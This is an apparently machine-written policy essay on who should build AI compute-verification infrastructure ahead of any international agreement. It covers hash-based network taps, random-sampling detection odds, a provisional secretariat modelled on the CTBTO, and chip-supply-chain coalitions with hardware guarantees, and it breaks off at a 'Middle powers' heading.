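# Who should build AI verification infrastructure before any agreement exists

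## What AI verification infrastructure is, and why build it before an agreement

AI verification means checking whether a state or company keeps to agreed rules about how it develops or uses artificial intelligence. The rules might cap the amount of computing used to build a new AI model, require safety tests before wide use, or forbid particular uses. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification as any process by which states assess each other's compliance. Arms control is the usual comparison, and they note that new ways of checking missiles helped the United States and the Soviet Union conclude the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

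Verification infrastructure means the devices, software, data centres, staff and procedures needed to check compliance with an agreement. Very little of it exists for AI. No agreement between the leading AI powers limits advanced AI, although the United States and China hold a bilateral dialogue on the subject. No treaty body has therefore ordered anyone to build the infrastructure, and it is unsettled who should build it and on whose authority.

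Most verification proposals start with chips. AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, but only computing power consists of physical objects that an outsider can count. Advanced AI chips come from a narrow supply chain, fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. But the work on those chips includes trade secrets, customers' private messages and possibly military files. An inspector who could read all of it could spy on the developer, so verification equipment has to show the other side only whether the agreed rule was followed.

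### One request, followed through a data centre

The most concrete account of how this might work is Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper sets out a working draft for the hardest case, two rival states with the best hackers in the world. The inspected party is the state or company whose computing is examined, and the checking party examines it. In a mutual agreement, each side is both. Suppose a rule allows a certain data centre to run only approved models.

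When a user sends a question to a chatbot, the question enters the data centre over an optical fibre, the chips compute an answer, and the answer leaves over the same fibre. A network tap on that fibre copies the passing traffic. The tap cannot single out the question, because the exchange is mixed into one continuous stream of bytes with file transfers, engineers' login sessions and other customers' messages. It divides the stream into groups of packets and computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of each group. Changing a single bit of the original gives a completely different hash, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the original.

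The inspected party keeps the full traffic on site, and only the hashes leave the building. An optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together to divide the light, sends the same hashes to both parties, and each records when they arrive. The inspected party also recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sent nothing else. It then writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work. From then on, it cannot swap an incriminating record for an innocent one, because the substitute would have a different hash.

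Days or months later, the checking party picks some of the hashes at random and demands the records behind them. The inspected party loads those records, along with the model and settings it declared, into a sealed computing environment inside its own facility, where each side has a computer it trusts. Each computer compares the records with the hashes, reruns the declared computation to see whether it gives the recorded answer (a step called recomputation), and checks that the model is on the approved list. If the two computers agree, a short verdict goes out over a link that both sides can watch. A pass verdict needs to contain only the sampled hashes, and a fail verdict lists the suspicious ones.

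Cankaya distinguishes three ways a check can go wrong. If a record is missing or does not match its hash, the inspected party has failed. If the recomputed answer differs from the recorded one, the declaration may have been false or a machine may have malfunctioned, and people have to find out which. If the two computers' results differ, no verdict is released and an investigation begins.

Recomputation is hard because different chips round numbers slightly differently, which can alter a model's answer. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced outputs exactly across several kinds of Nvidia chip by emulating the original hardware in software, given the right information about the original run. That result applies to models answering requests. Training a model occupies large numbers of chips for weeks, and repeating even part of it is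 much more demanding.

The tap looks like a modest engineering project. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their design does not cover recomputing the work, judging whether it was permitted, or finding undeclared data centres. It also does not prevent secret work inside the building, but aims to stop the results from getting out through the tapped cables. The scheme therefore depends on guards, cameras and sensors to make sure that no other cable or radio link exists.

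### What a random sample can catch

Recomputing everything would take a second data centre about as large as the first. Sampling avoids this. Let f be the share of the work that breaks the declaration, and let n be the number of pieces that the checking party draws at random. One draw misses the violation with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one bad piece is therefore

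1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the work violates the rules (f = 1%) and a verifier checks 300 randomly chosen pieces (n = 300), the chance that every check misses is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of catching a violation is about 95%. The size of the data centre hardly matters, since 300 checks are as good for a billion pieces of work as for a million. Catching violations that make up a smaller share of the work takes more checks.

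| Share of work undeclared | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

Checks also add up over time. A site that cheats steadily on 0.1% of its work has a good chance of surviving one day of 300 checks, but over thirty days it faces 9,000 checks and almost certain discovery. Cankaya relies on this when he assumes that a party to an agreement wants to cheat unnoticed, since that party would have to escape detection in every check.

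The formula holds only under conditions that somebody has to create. The draw must cover all the work, but work in a hidden building or behind an untapped cable has no chance of being selected. The inspected party must commit to its records before it learns which ones the checking party will pick. Each check must also detect any violation in the work it examines. If checks detect only half of those violations, the 95% in the example falls to about 78%.

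f also doesn't measure harm. One piece of work in ten thousand might be idle chat or the one that mattered, and Cankaya leaves open how much covert computing would be enough to defeat an agreement. False alarms are another problem. If one honest check in 10,000 fails because of a technical fault, 300 checks a day produce about eleven false alarms a year. Treating each one as a deliberate violation would soon wreck the agreement, but dismissing them all would give a real cheat an excuse.

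### The other components

The example deals with one known building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the larger problem into confirming that declared computing was what its owner said it was and confirming that no undeclared computing is going on. It proposes several largely independent layers of checking, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the rest.

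In attestation, a chip or device produces a cryptographically signed statement about what it is or what it has run. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, does this while keeping the data hidden during processing. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks that confidential computing is probably adequate for commercial secrets but would not count on it against a determined United States or China. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia already has a simpler, related tool in commercial use, which checks the identity and location of its chips and covers more than 100,000 of them.

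Power metering compares the electricity a site draws with the amount its declared work should need. A neutral data centre is a secure site that both sides oversee, where sensitive checks run and only the agreed result leaves. Harack and colleagues make the neutral data centre a central part of their scheme, while Cankaya puts the sealed environment for these checks inside the inspected party's own facility.

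People can do some verification without new technology. Inspectors can visit data centres, count chips and install cameras, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such physical access can often stand in for devices that are not ready. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff may expose a violation that no device would detect, though Baker and colleagues note that this depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

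Satellite images and other intelligence help find hidden data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips through the supply chain to be more useful than searching for secret sites, because small, scattered data centres may be able to train a model together.

### A very small field

Hardly anyone works on AI verification infrastructure. Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimated in August 2026 that about 15 full-time engineers worldwide were building the technology, in fewer than a dozen projects on which funders had spent less than £15 million. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put the field at "barely 50 people" and called even that optimistic.

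The two figures may not conflict, since a count of full-time engineers leaves out policy researchers and people who work on the subject part-time. Neither source explains how it counted. Milton also has a declared interest, since he runs Amodo, a hardware firm in Sheffield that builds verification equipment, and he is urging the British government to support such work. But even with an error of a factor of three, the field would still be small. By Milton's count, fewer than three of the projects have more than five full-time staff.

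### The case for starting now

Demand for the tools grew suddenly in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", about the prospect that AI systems will soon do most of the research that improves AI. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Next Web reported the initial number of signatures in its headline, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later quoted a figure of 1,324, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

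The signatories asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and IFP noted that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims. The letter also doesn't specify who should build the infrastructure. The signatories want Washington to "support" an international effort, which could mean paying for one, leading one or endorsing someone else's.

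The most obvious reason to begin before there is a treaty is that verification infrastructure may take years to build. In a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. Elsewhere they say "a few years". The work would consist of making and installing narrow-purpose devices in data centres and setting up a neutral site for the checks. They think that devices outside the chips might need only months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years to spread through the world's stock.

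These are informed judgements about equipment that nobody had built at scale, so the exact number deserves little weight. The order of magnitude is more credible, because Scher and Thiergart similarly judged that most of the mechanisms they examined needed years of research first. Political demand for an agreement can arise much faster. Baker and colleagues mention the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that brought deep and fairly quick cooperation between states. A government that wanted an AI agreement after such a shock would have to rely on whatever tools already existed.

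In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who describes himself as no expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. He expects that verification tools would let the data centres turn back on. IFP makes much the same argument about the word "pacing", which it fears could become a euphemism for a pause. On this view, early work matters even if a crude agreement is possible without it, because such an agreement would be so costly that few governments would sign.

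The larger claim is that verification makes more agreements possible. Each side may prefer mutual restraint to a race but refuse to hold back because it fears the other will cheat. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 3, an open race at 2, and racing in secret while its rival holds back at 4. Suppose also that a state caught cheating loses the agreement and returns to the race. If p is the chance that the other side catches it, cheating is worth 4(1 − p) + 2p on average, which is below the 3 it gets from mutual restraint when p is more than one half. If the violation involves 1% of the work, 69 random checks are enough to raise p above one half, provided the conditions on the sampling formula hold.

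The argument fails if the state expects to win the race and values it at 3.5, because it will then turn down mutual restraint even when p equals 1. A state could realistically be in this position. Verification can remove the fear of being cheated, but it cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Scher and Thiergart themselves acknowledge that international cooperation might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if export controls on chips and strong security around AI models preserved the American lead, since Washington could then govern the most advanced AI through its own laws. Harack and colleagues say that without political will AI computing will remain largely unverifiable.

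The counter-claim limits what early building can promise, but it does not show that the work would be wasted. Governments change their views of who is winning the race, and how dangerous it is, faster than engineers can build a tap that withstands attack by a hostile intelligence service. Some of the equipment would also be useful without a treaty. A customer could confirm which model was answering, and a regulator could check a company's claims without seeing its secrets. But Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, which is one reason it matters who builds the equipment.

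### What "building" covers, and four tests for a builder

"Building verification infrastructure" sounds like one task. It is at least eight, and they call for different people.

- Research settles the open technical questions, such as how to recognise code that someone has written to fool a recomputation.
- Prototyping turns a design into a device that works on real AI hardware. Amodo, for example, is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia chips.
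- Hostile testing sets skilled attackers on the prototype, with permission to break it and an incentive to report how.
- Standards fix the common details, from the format of a manifest to the number of false alarms that both sides will tolerate.
- Manufacture produces the devices in quantity, through a supply chain that neither side can secretly corrupt.
- Installation puts them on every relevant cable, with both sides able to inspect the work.
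- Operation goes on for as long as the agreement does. Staff guard the sites, draw the samples and keep the equipment running.
- Judging results means deciding whether a mismatch was a fault or a violation. Cankaya treats that as partly a political question and leaves it out of his design.

A university group can do research in public without anyone's permission, but it could not station guards in a Chinese data centre or declare the United States in breach of a treaty. Each candidate therefore needs testing separately for each job, and four tests cover most of what can go wrong.

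Legitimacy is whether the states and people affected accept the builder's right to do the job. Technical competence is whether the builder has the engineers, hardware access and security skill to make equipment that withstands a hostile state. Acceptability to rivals is whether a state that distrusts the builder would let the builder's equipment in and believe its results. A builder can be legitimate at home and still be unacceptable to a rival. For example, if an American agency acted under an act of Congress, Americans would accept its right to do the job, but China might never let its devices in.

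The fourth test is the risk of capture, meaning that a builder's work comes to favor the interests of those who fund, host or staff it, or who are subject to its checks. Capture can happen without bribery or even bad faith. A firm that hopes to sell taps has a reason to conclude that taps are the right solution, and a laboratory that borrows its chips from an AI company has a reason not to publish test results that would embarrass that company.

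## A provisional international secretariat

The first candidate is an international staff that would prepare a verification system before any treaty requires one. Rival states would govern it jointly, share its costs and send their own citizens to work in it. It would be provisional because a permanent organisation would take over once a treaty was in force.

### Why rivals might want a joint body

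If American engineers build the network tap for a Chinese data centre, the operators there have to believe that it sends out only hashes. If Chinese engineers build it, American officials have to believe that it does not hide some of the traffic. A team that worked for both governments, with engineers from each side choosing the parts and reading the code, would reduce both fears. Harack and colleagues think that rivals must develop some parts of verification technology either together or in public, and note that American and Soviet teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War.

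The neutral data centre needs a joint body even more. Harack and colleagues would put the centre under the control of a third country or an international institution, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed. They lean towards a host not strongly aligned with either side, and say that several sites in different countries would stop any one host from threatening a shutdown to win concessions. Someone has to hire the guards, replace failed machines and keep the logs for as long as the agreement lasts. An agency of one rival could hardly do this for the other, and a private contractor would be subject to its home country's courts and intelligence services.

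Governments also have an administrative reason to set up the body before a crisis. An international organisation cannot hire anyone until its members adopt staff rules, or spend money until they agree on a budget and an auditor. It needs a host country that will grant its staff legal immunity, and contracts with every state where it installs equipment. These steps require negotiation but no new technology. Governments that had completed them in advance could spend the first weeks after a shock negotiating the rule itself.

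### The test-ban Commission

The closest precedent comes from nuclear arms control. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, on 10 September 1996. Ten weeks later, the states that had signed it set up a Preparatory Commission to prepare its verification system. The treaty is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. According to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, nine of those ratifications are missing, although 187 states have signed and 178 have ratified. The Vienna-based Commission, usually called the CTBTO after the organisation it is preparing, has therefore been preparing for almost thirty years.

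CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) makes every state that signs the treaty a member of the commission, whether or not it has ratified. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, so both help to govern and pay for a system to check a ban that is not yet in force. Members share the costs using the UN's budget scale, and a state that falls more than a year behind loses its vote. Members try to decide by consensus. If that fails, the chairman postpones the vote for 24 hours and keeps looking for agreement. After that, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide a matter of substance.

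The Commission appoints an Executive Secretary and a provisional Technical Secretariat, which may employ only citizens of signatory states. In 1996 the signatories gave the Commission a detailed list of tasks: build the monitoring network and a data centre, run both provisionally, write an operating manual for each monitoring technology, train inspectors, and buy and test their equipment. The Commission also took over a technical trial that an international group of scientists had begun before the treaty existed.

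The network has four kinds of station. Seismic stations measure vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases. Their measurements travel over secure links to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which sends the data and its own analyses to the member states. The states themselves decide whether anyone has broken the ban.

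The plan calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories. By 30 June 2025, the Commission had installed 301 of the stations and certified 292 as meeting its technical requirements (CTBTO, 2025). A month later the secretariat had 340 staff from 92 countries, 227 in professional posts, as CTBTO (2025) reported to a conference of the treaty's supporters. Its budget is somewhat over 100 million dollars a year, and CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* reports that about 80% goes to verification.

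The unfinished network has already detected nuclear tests. North Korea carried out its first on 9 October 2006, and most estimates put the yield below one kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's. More than twenty of the network's seismic stations registered the explosion, and about two weeks later a station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, picked up traces of radioactive xenon.

North Korea had not signed the treaty and hosted no stations, but seismic waves cross borders, so instruments in other countries could register the test without its consent. Very little of what happens inside a data centre can be measured from abroad. Satellite images can show the building and help estimate its power supply, but an AI secretariat would need the owner's permission for almost every device that checked the computing itself.

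### Starting without a treaty text

The test-ban signatories had a finished treaty. It named the four monitoring technologies and listed the stations, so the secretariat's engineers knew how many to build and what each had to measure. The Commission's record is good evidence that a secretariat can do useful work for decades before a treaty takes effect, but much weaker evidence that one can work before anyone has written the treaty.

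An AI secretariat would first need founders and a founding document, which would not have to limit AI. States could sign a narrower agreement covering only joint work on verification, with a budget, a staff and a list of projects. Harack and colleagues count agreements to pool resources among those that states can already verify, because the institutions they create usually give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pooled resources. Their example from a sensitive field is the European Coal and Steel Community, through which former enemies managed two industries essential to war.

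The UN General Assembly could create the secretariat by resolution, which would give nearly every state a claim to a say in it. But the Assembly cannot require American or Chinese companies to open their data centres, and the US and Chinese governments, whose cooperation matters most, might ignore a body in which they held two of 193 votes.

Washington and Beijing could instead set up a small joint office by memorandum, and they already have a forum where they could discuss it. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua's CISS, reports that their leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In September they set the next round for November and agreed to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks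 About AI* (2026).

It is less clear who would run such an office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the US nor the Chinese government has an institution that combines the technical ability to test models with authority over national security and diplomatic coordination. China at least assigns AI to its Foreign Ministry's arms control department, while in Washington the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for it.

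The founders would also have to tell the secretariat what to prepare for. Harack and colleagues rate how well states could verify different kinds of agreement:

| Kind of agreement | If adopted today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
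| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Current diplomacy mostly concerns the last two rows. Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) describes the proposed incident channel, which would let each government warn the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Outside experts have concentrated on weapons. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes recommendations by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wants an explicit ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly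 endorsed these ideas.

A secretariat that worked on this agenda would take on the hardest verification problems. Preparing for rules on data centres looks like the better choice, because five years of effort would make the most difference there, but the founders would be working ahead of the diplomats and betting on a rule that the two governments may never adopt.

Even if governments agreed on the subject, they would still have to decide how much checking is enough. An August 2026 article in the American defence and foreign policy publication War on the Rocks describes the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical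 expert. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

The same dispute could arise over random sampling. A secretariat's engineers could build equipment for 1,000 or 3,000 checks, but only governments can decide which number satisfies them.

Until then, a secretariat could develop what almost any rule on data centres would need: a network tap, a common format for hashes and manifests, a sealed room for recomputation and a course for inspectors. Its founders would also be wise to set an end date. The signatories of the nuclear test-ban treaty set none for their Preparatory Commission, which will exist until the treaty's parties finish their first conference. That conference cannot meet until the nine remaining required states ratify the treaty.

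### Current proposals

The article in War on the Rocks gives the clearest account of what an AI secretariat might do once an agreement exists. In its example, the United States and China promise to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing on the covered chips. Both countries could continue developing AI, but each would get warning of what the other was about to train.

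National law in each country would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow set of those records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it found discrepancies, it would ask for managed access, an inspection in which the host can limit what the inspectors see. The two governments would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

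This secretariat would only compare records and request inspections. Governments would compel companies to produce the records. The article also assumes, without argument, that both countries value warning more than secrecy, which would not be true of a government that expected to win the race.

Harack and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect verification, and the choice between them would decide how large a secretariat has to be. In direct verification, a state or an international institution examines the other side's activities itself. Indirect verification relies on an intermediate regulator. For example, a national agency might inspect the data centres, while an international body would judge only whether that agency applies the agreed standards. Civil aviation, shipping and finance have arrangements of this kind. Countries can also send experts to review one another, as they do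 in the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering.

The checking party will usually prefer direct verification because it gives more reliable information, while the inspected party will prefer indirect verification because it protects secrets. The difference is large for AI, since a direct secretariat needs engineers who can find a hidden cable in a hostile country's data centre, while an indirect one can do most of its work by reviewing national regulators. But an indirect secretariat would depend on Chinese and American officials to report their own countries' violations, and rivals lack that kind of trust in each other.

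Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable, but they think institutions are most valuable when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. Two states may need less. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites without an international inspectorate. An agreement between only the United States and China could work the same way, apart from the neutral data centre. The case for a secretariat becomes stronger once other countries matter. According to the article in War on the Rocks, they probably would, because they host chips, cloud services and parts of distributed training runs.

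A new international AI organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), already exists. China proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Iran joined in August, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, and the members have since held a first summit in Beijing.

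WAICO shows that states can found an AI organisation within about a year, at least when its purposes are broad and its members are on good terms. But Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists WAICO's announced purposes as international cooperation, global governance, and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, none of which amounts to verification.

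Membership would be a problem too. No member of the G7 or the European Union has joined WAICO, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, although António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the opening conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join, but UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI and chip supply chains from China. As things stand, American officials would be unlikely to accept equipment from an organisation that China founded and hosts and that the United States has not joined.

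### Objections and replies

International organisations start slowly. The test-ban Commission's first session broke off on 22 November 1996, three days after the founding resolution, because delegates could not agree on its budget, structure or personnel (Johnson 1996, *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO*). The secretariat started work the following March and has since certified about ten stations a year. AI companies replace their chips every few years, so an AI secretariat working at that pace might approve a device after the machines it was meant for had gone out of use.

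Hiring would add to the delay. The test-ban secretariat employs fewer than four people per country represented, and that spread helps make it legitimate. But few engineers can build AI verification equipment, and they come from a handful of countries. AI companies also pay far more than international organisations.

A network tap is much easier to put in place than a seismic station on a remote island. The founders could start with a few dozen engineers on loan from governments and universities, and accept voluntary contributions, as the test-ban Commission is allowed to, instead of waiting for a full budget. This answers the objection about staff numbers better than the one about politics, because the delegates of 1996 already had an agreed treaty and still could not settle on a budget in their first week.

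A second worry is that one member could block everything. Under the Commission's rules no member has a formal veto, because two-thirds of the members can decide when consensus fails. But this rule may be hard to apply to AI. In an organisation with two members, each has a veto whatever the voting rule. In a large one, a majority could outvote the United States or China, and the outvoted country could refuse to let inspectors in.

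The same difficulty appears in the equipment. Harack and colleagues discuss chips that run only with a licence, and suggest splitting the power to issue licences among several holders of cryptographic keys. If every key is necessary, each holder has a veto, and destroying a single key would block all future licences. If three keys out of five are enough, no one holder can block the system, but each has to accept that others may overrule it. A secretariat's founders could build either voting rule into the hardware, but they would still have to agree on which one.

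The third objection is that an international laboratory might have to wait for the newest chips, which belong to companies in a few countries. American export rules make this worse because they can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export. A laboratory with Chinese engineers could therefore need an American licence before starting work on a chip.

Much of the equipment could avoid this problem. Harack and colleagues emphasise devices that sit outside the chip, partly because they also work with older chips and with chips too complicated to inspect after manufacture. The test-ban system's secretariat certifies outside laboratories and pays them to analyse samples, and an AI secretariat could do the same with laboratories that already have the machines. For recomputation, the secretariat would still need either the same kind of chip or software emulation like Cankaya's.

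The most serious objection is that an international staff could spread the secrets it was meant to protect. Engineers would learn how the equipment works and perhaps how to defeat it, and inspectors might see how a leading laboratory organises its work. Either could tell their government. Harack and colleagues describe the general problem as making an institution open enough for its members to trust but secure enough for sensitive work, and note that people have long debated this problem over the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

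If the equipment designs are public and anyone can win a prize for finding a flaw, an engineer who takes them home gives little away. The content of particular tests, such as the questions that a checking party puts to a rival's model, must still be kept from the public. The sealed computing environment would show staff only the verdict on inspected data. Harack and colleagues consider travel restrictions for assessors who have to see sensitive material. They suggest giving assessors the most sensitive work early in their tenure and less sensitive work afterwards, so that they stay useful while the restrictions last.

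Records can leak secrets even if all staff are honest. The article in War on the Rocks warns that a long series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could combine them with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. A government also has to consider what better AI systems might later extract from the stored data. The article therefore recommends that each monitoring channel separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that the inspected party be able to check what the secretariat collected, kept and passed on. It leaves open whether this would work against a hostile state.

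These risks are a reason to keep the secretariat small and have it keep few records. It could certify equipment, run the neutral data centre and compare verdicts for both sides without holding much worth stealing. But a secretariat that small would have to get its prototypes from others.

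## A coalition of like-minded states

A few governments that already trust one another could build prototype verification equipment without a treaty or their rivals' consent. They could sign a short agreement, pool some money and test the equipment in their own data centres. Once it worked, they could offer it to a wider group, which could then negotiate the rules without waiting for the technology to be developed.

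One government could host a mock inspection at a data centre, hiding violations for another government's inspectors to find. Milton suggests running such trials in Britain's AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres, and on national research computers. He points out that Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites as the Cold War was ending, to learn whether a host could prove compliance without revealing secrets.

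A small group of states could afford verification research. Milton, whose firm would benefit, estimates that a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. By contrast, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match the spending of the largest American technology companies, which it projects will exceed $700 billion in 2026.

Two different groups of states could form such a coalition. The states that control the chip supply chain could change the chips. Middle powers, countries with diplomatic weight but no leading AI developer, could not do that, but they have a better claim to neutrality.

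### States that control the chip supply chain

American companies design most advanced AI chips, and Taiwan manufactures them. The Netherlands supplies the machines that print their circuits, South Korea much of their memory, and Japan essential materials and tools. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each sensitive good that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. These five governments, acting together, could therefore have verification features built into most advanced chips before they left the factory.

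Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement". Governments would first register every advanced chip under a unique identifier, then use random audits to track chips from owner to owner, and later add features to the chips themselves. A country could import advanced chips only if an international AI agency had certified its regulation of AI. This rule would give importers a strong reason to accept inspection, but it is hard to imagine Taiwan withholding chips from the United States if it were not certified.

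Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, is the closest thing to a chip coalition today. The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom signed its first declaration in December 2025, and it had 24 signatories by September 2026, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026). In November its members promised stronger safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of AI technology, and agreed to set up working groups on supply-chain weaknesses (Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*).

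Those working groups could agree on a common chip standard, but Pax Silica exists to win the competition with China. Jacob Helberg, the American official who created it, described the aim as an advantage "so steep, so insurmountable that no adversary or competitor can scale it". *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a leaked State Department letter warned 35 partner countries in August that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. China would have good reason to treat a verification feature from this group as a weapon.

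In March 2026, a US House committee approved a bill to require location checks on advanced AI chips, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). These checks tell the seller's government where a buyer's chip is, but a mutual agreement would also have to let the buyer's government check the seller.

### Chips that check both sides

Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a mutual version in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, written for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a small extra processor that sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It can produce evidence about what the chip has run, and it can be used to make binding commitments about what the chip will run.

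The proposed agreement would begin with a group of states, ideally every state able to produce AI chips. The members would agree on rules for AI and add the guarantee processors to a large share of their new data-centre chips. Each member would then use the processors to show the others that it was keeping the rules. The chips could still run anything, and their users would know what evidence they were giving and could refuse. If a member broke the rules or stopped supplying evidence, the others would respond outside the chip, probably by dropping the rules themselves.

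Would such an agreement last? A simplified version of Aarne and Petrie's calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose a state values the existing balance of power at 1, winning the AI race at 1.5, and either losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If breaking the agreement first would give it a 75% chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, slightly more than staying in. Now let c be the chance that a renewed race ends in catastrophe. Cheating is then worth

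1.125 × (1 − c)

which is less than 1 once c is above about 11%. Aarne and Petrie's own estimate is that a perceived risk of about 10% could be enough. A government that rated the risk at 2% would still cheat, so the agreement depends heavily on how dangerous its members believe the race to be.

Aarne and Petrie also consider chips that enforce the rules by refusing forbidden work, with any change to the rules needing signatures from the participating states. They think this would probably be less stable than using chips that only supply evidence. A state that secretly found a way around the restrictions could race ahead while everyone else's chips were still locked. With evidence-only chips, the other members could abandon the rules as soon as they discovered the cheating.

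The five supply-chain states could not complete this agreement alone, because China makes its own AI chips. The United States has also restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022 (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). Most of the chips with guarantee processors would therefore be in America and its partner countries, and China could learn what American companies were doing before it had to show anything in return. The United States might refuse to go first, or it might do so to persuade China to add the same processors to its own chips.

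Chips already in use are another gap because they lack the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on chipmakers' records, followed by recalling some of the chips to add the processor. They think a census could find most of these chips, since a few large companies own the great majority. The census could not prove that a government had no secret data centre.

China would also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One remedy they discuss is to put two guarantee processors on each device, one from each bloc, and have the device shut down if their outputs disagree. They suppose, for illustration, that this might raise the security hardware's cost from 5% of the chip's to 10%. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, which might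 mean nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. A coalition that planned for this from the start could build its half of a joint device, and China could supply the other half when it joined.

### Middle powers

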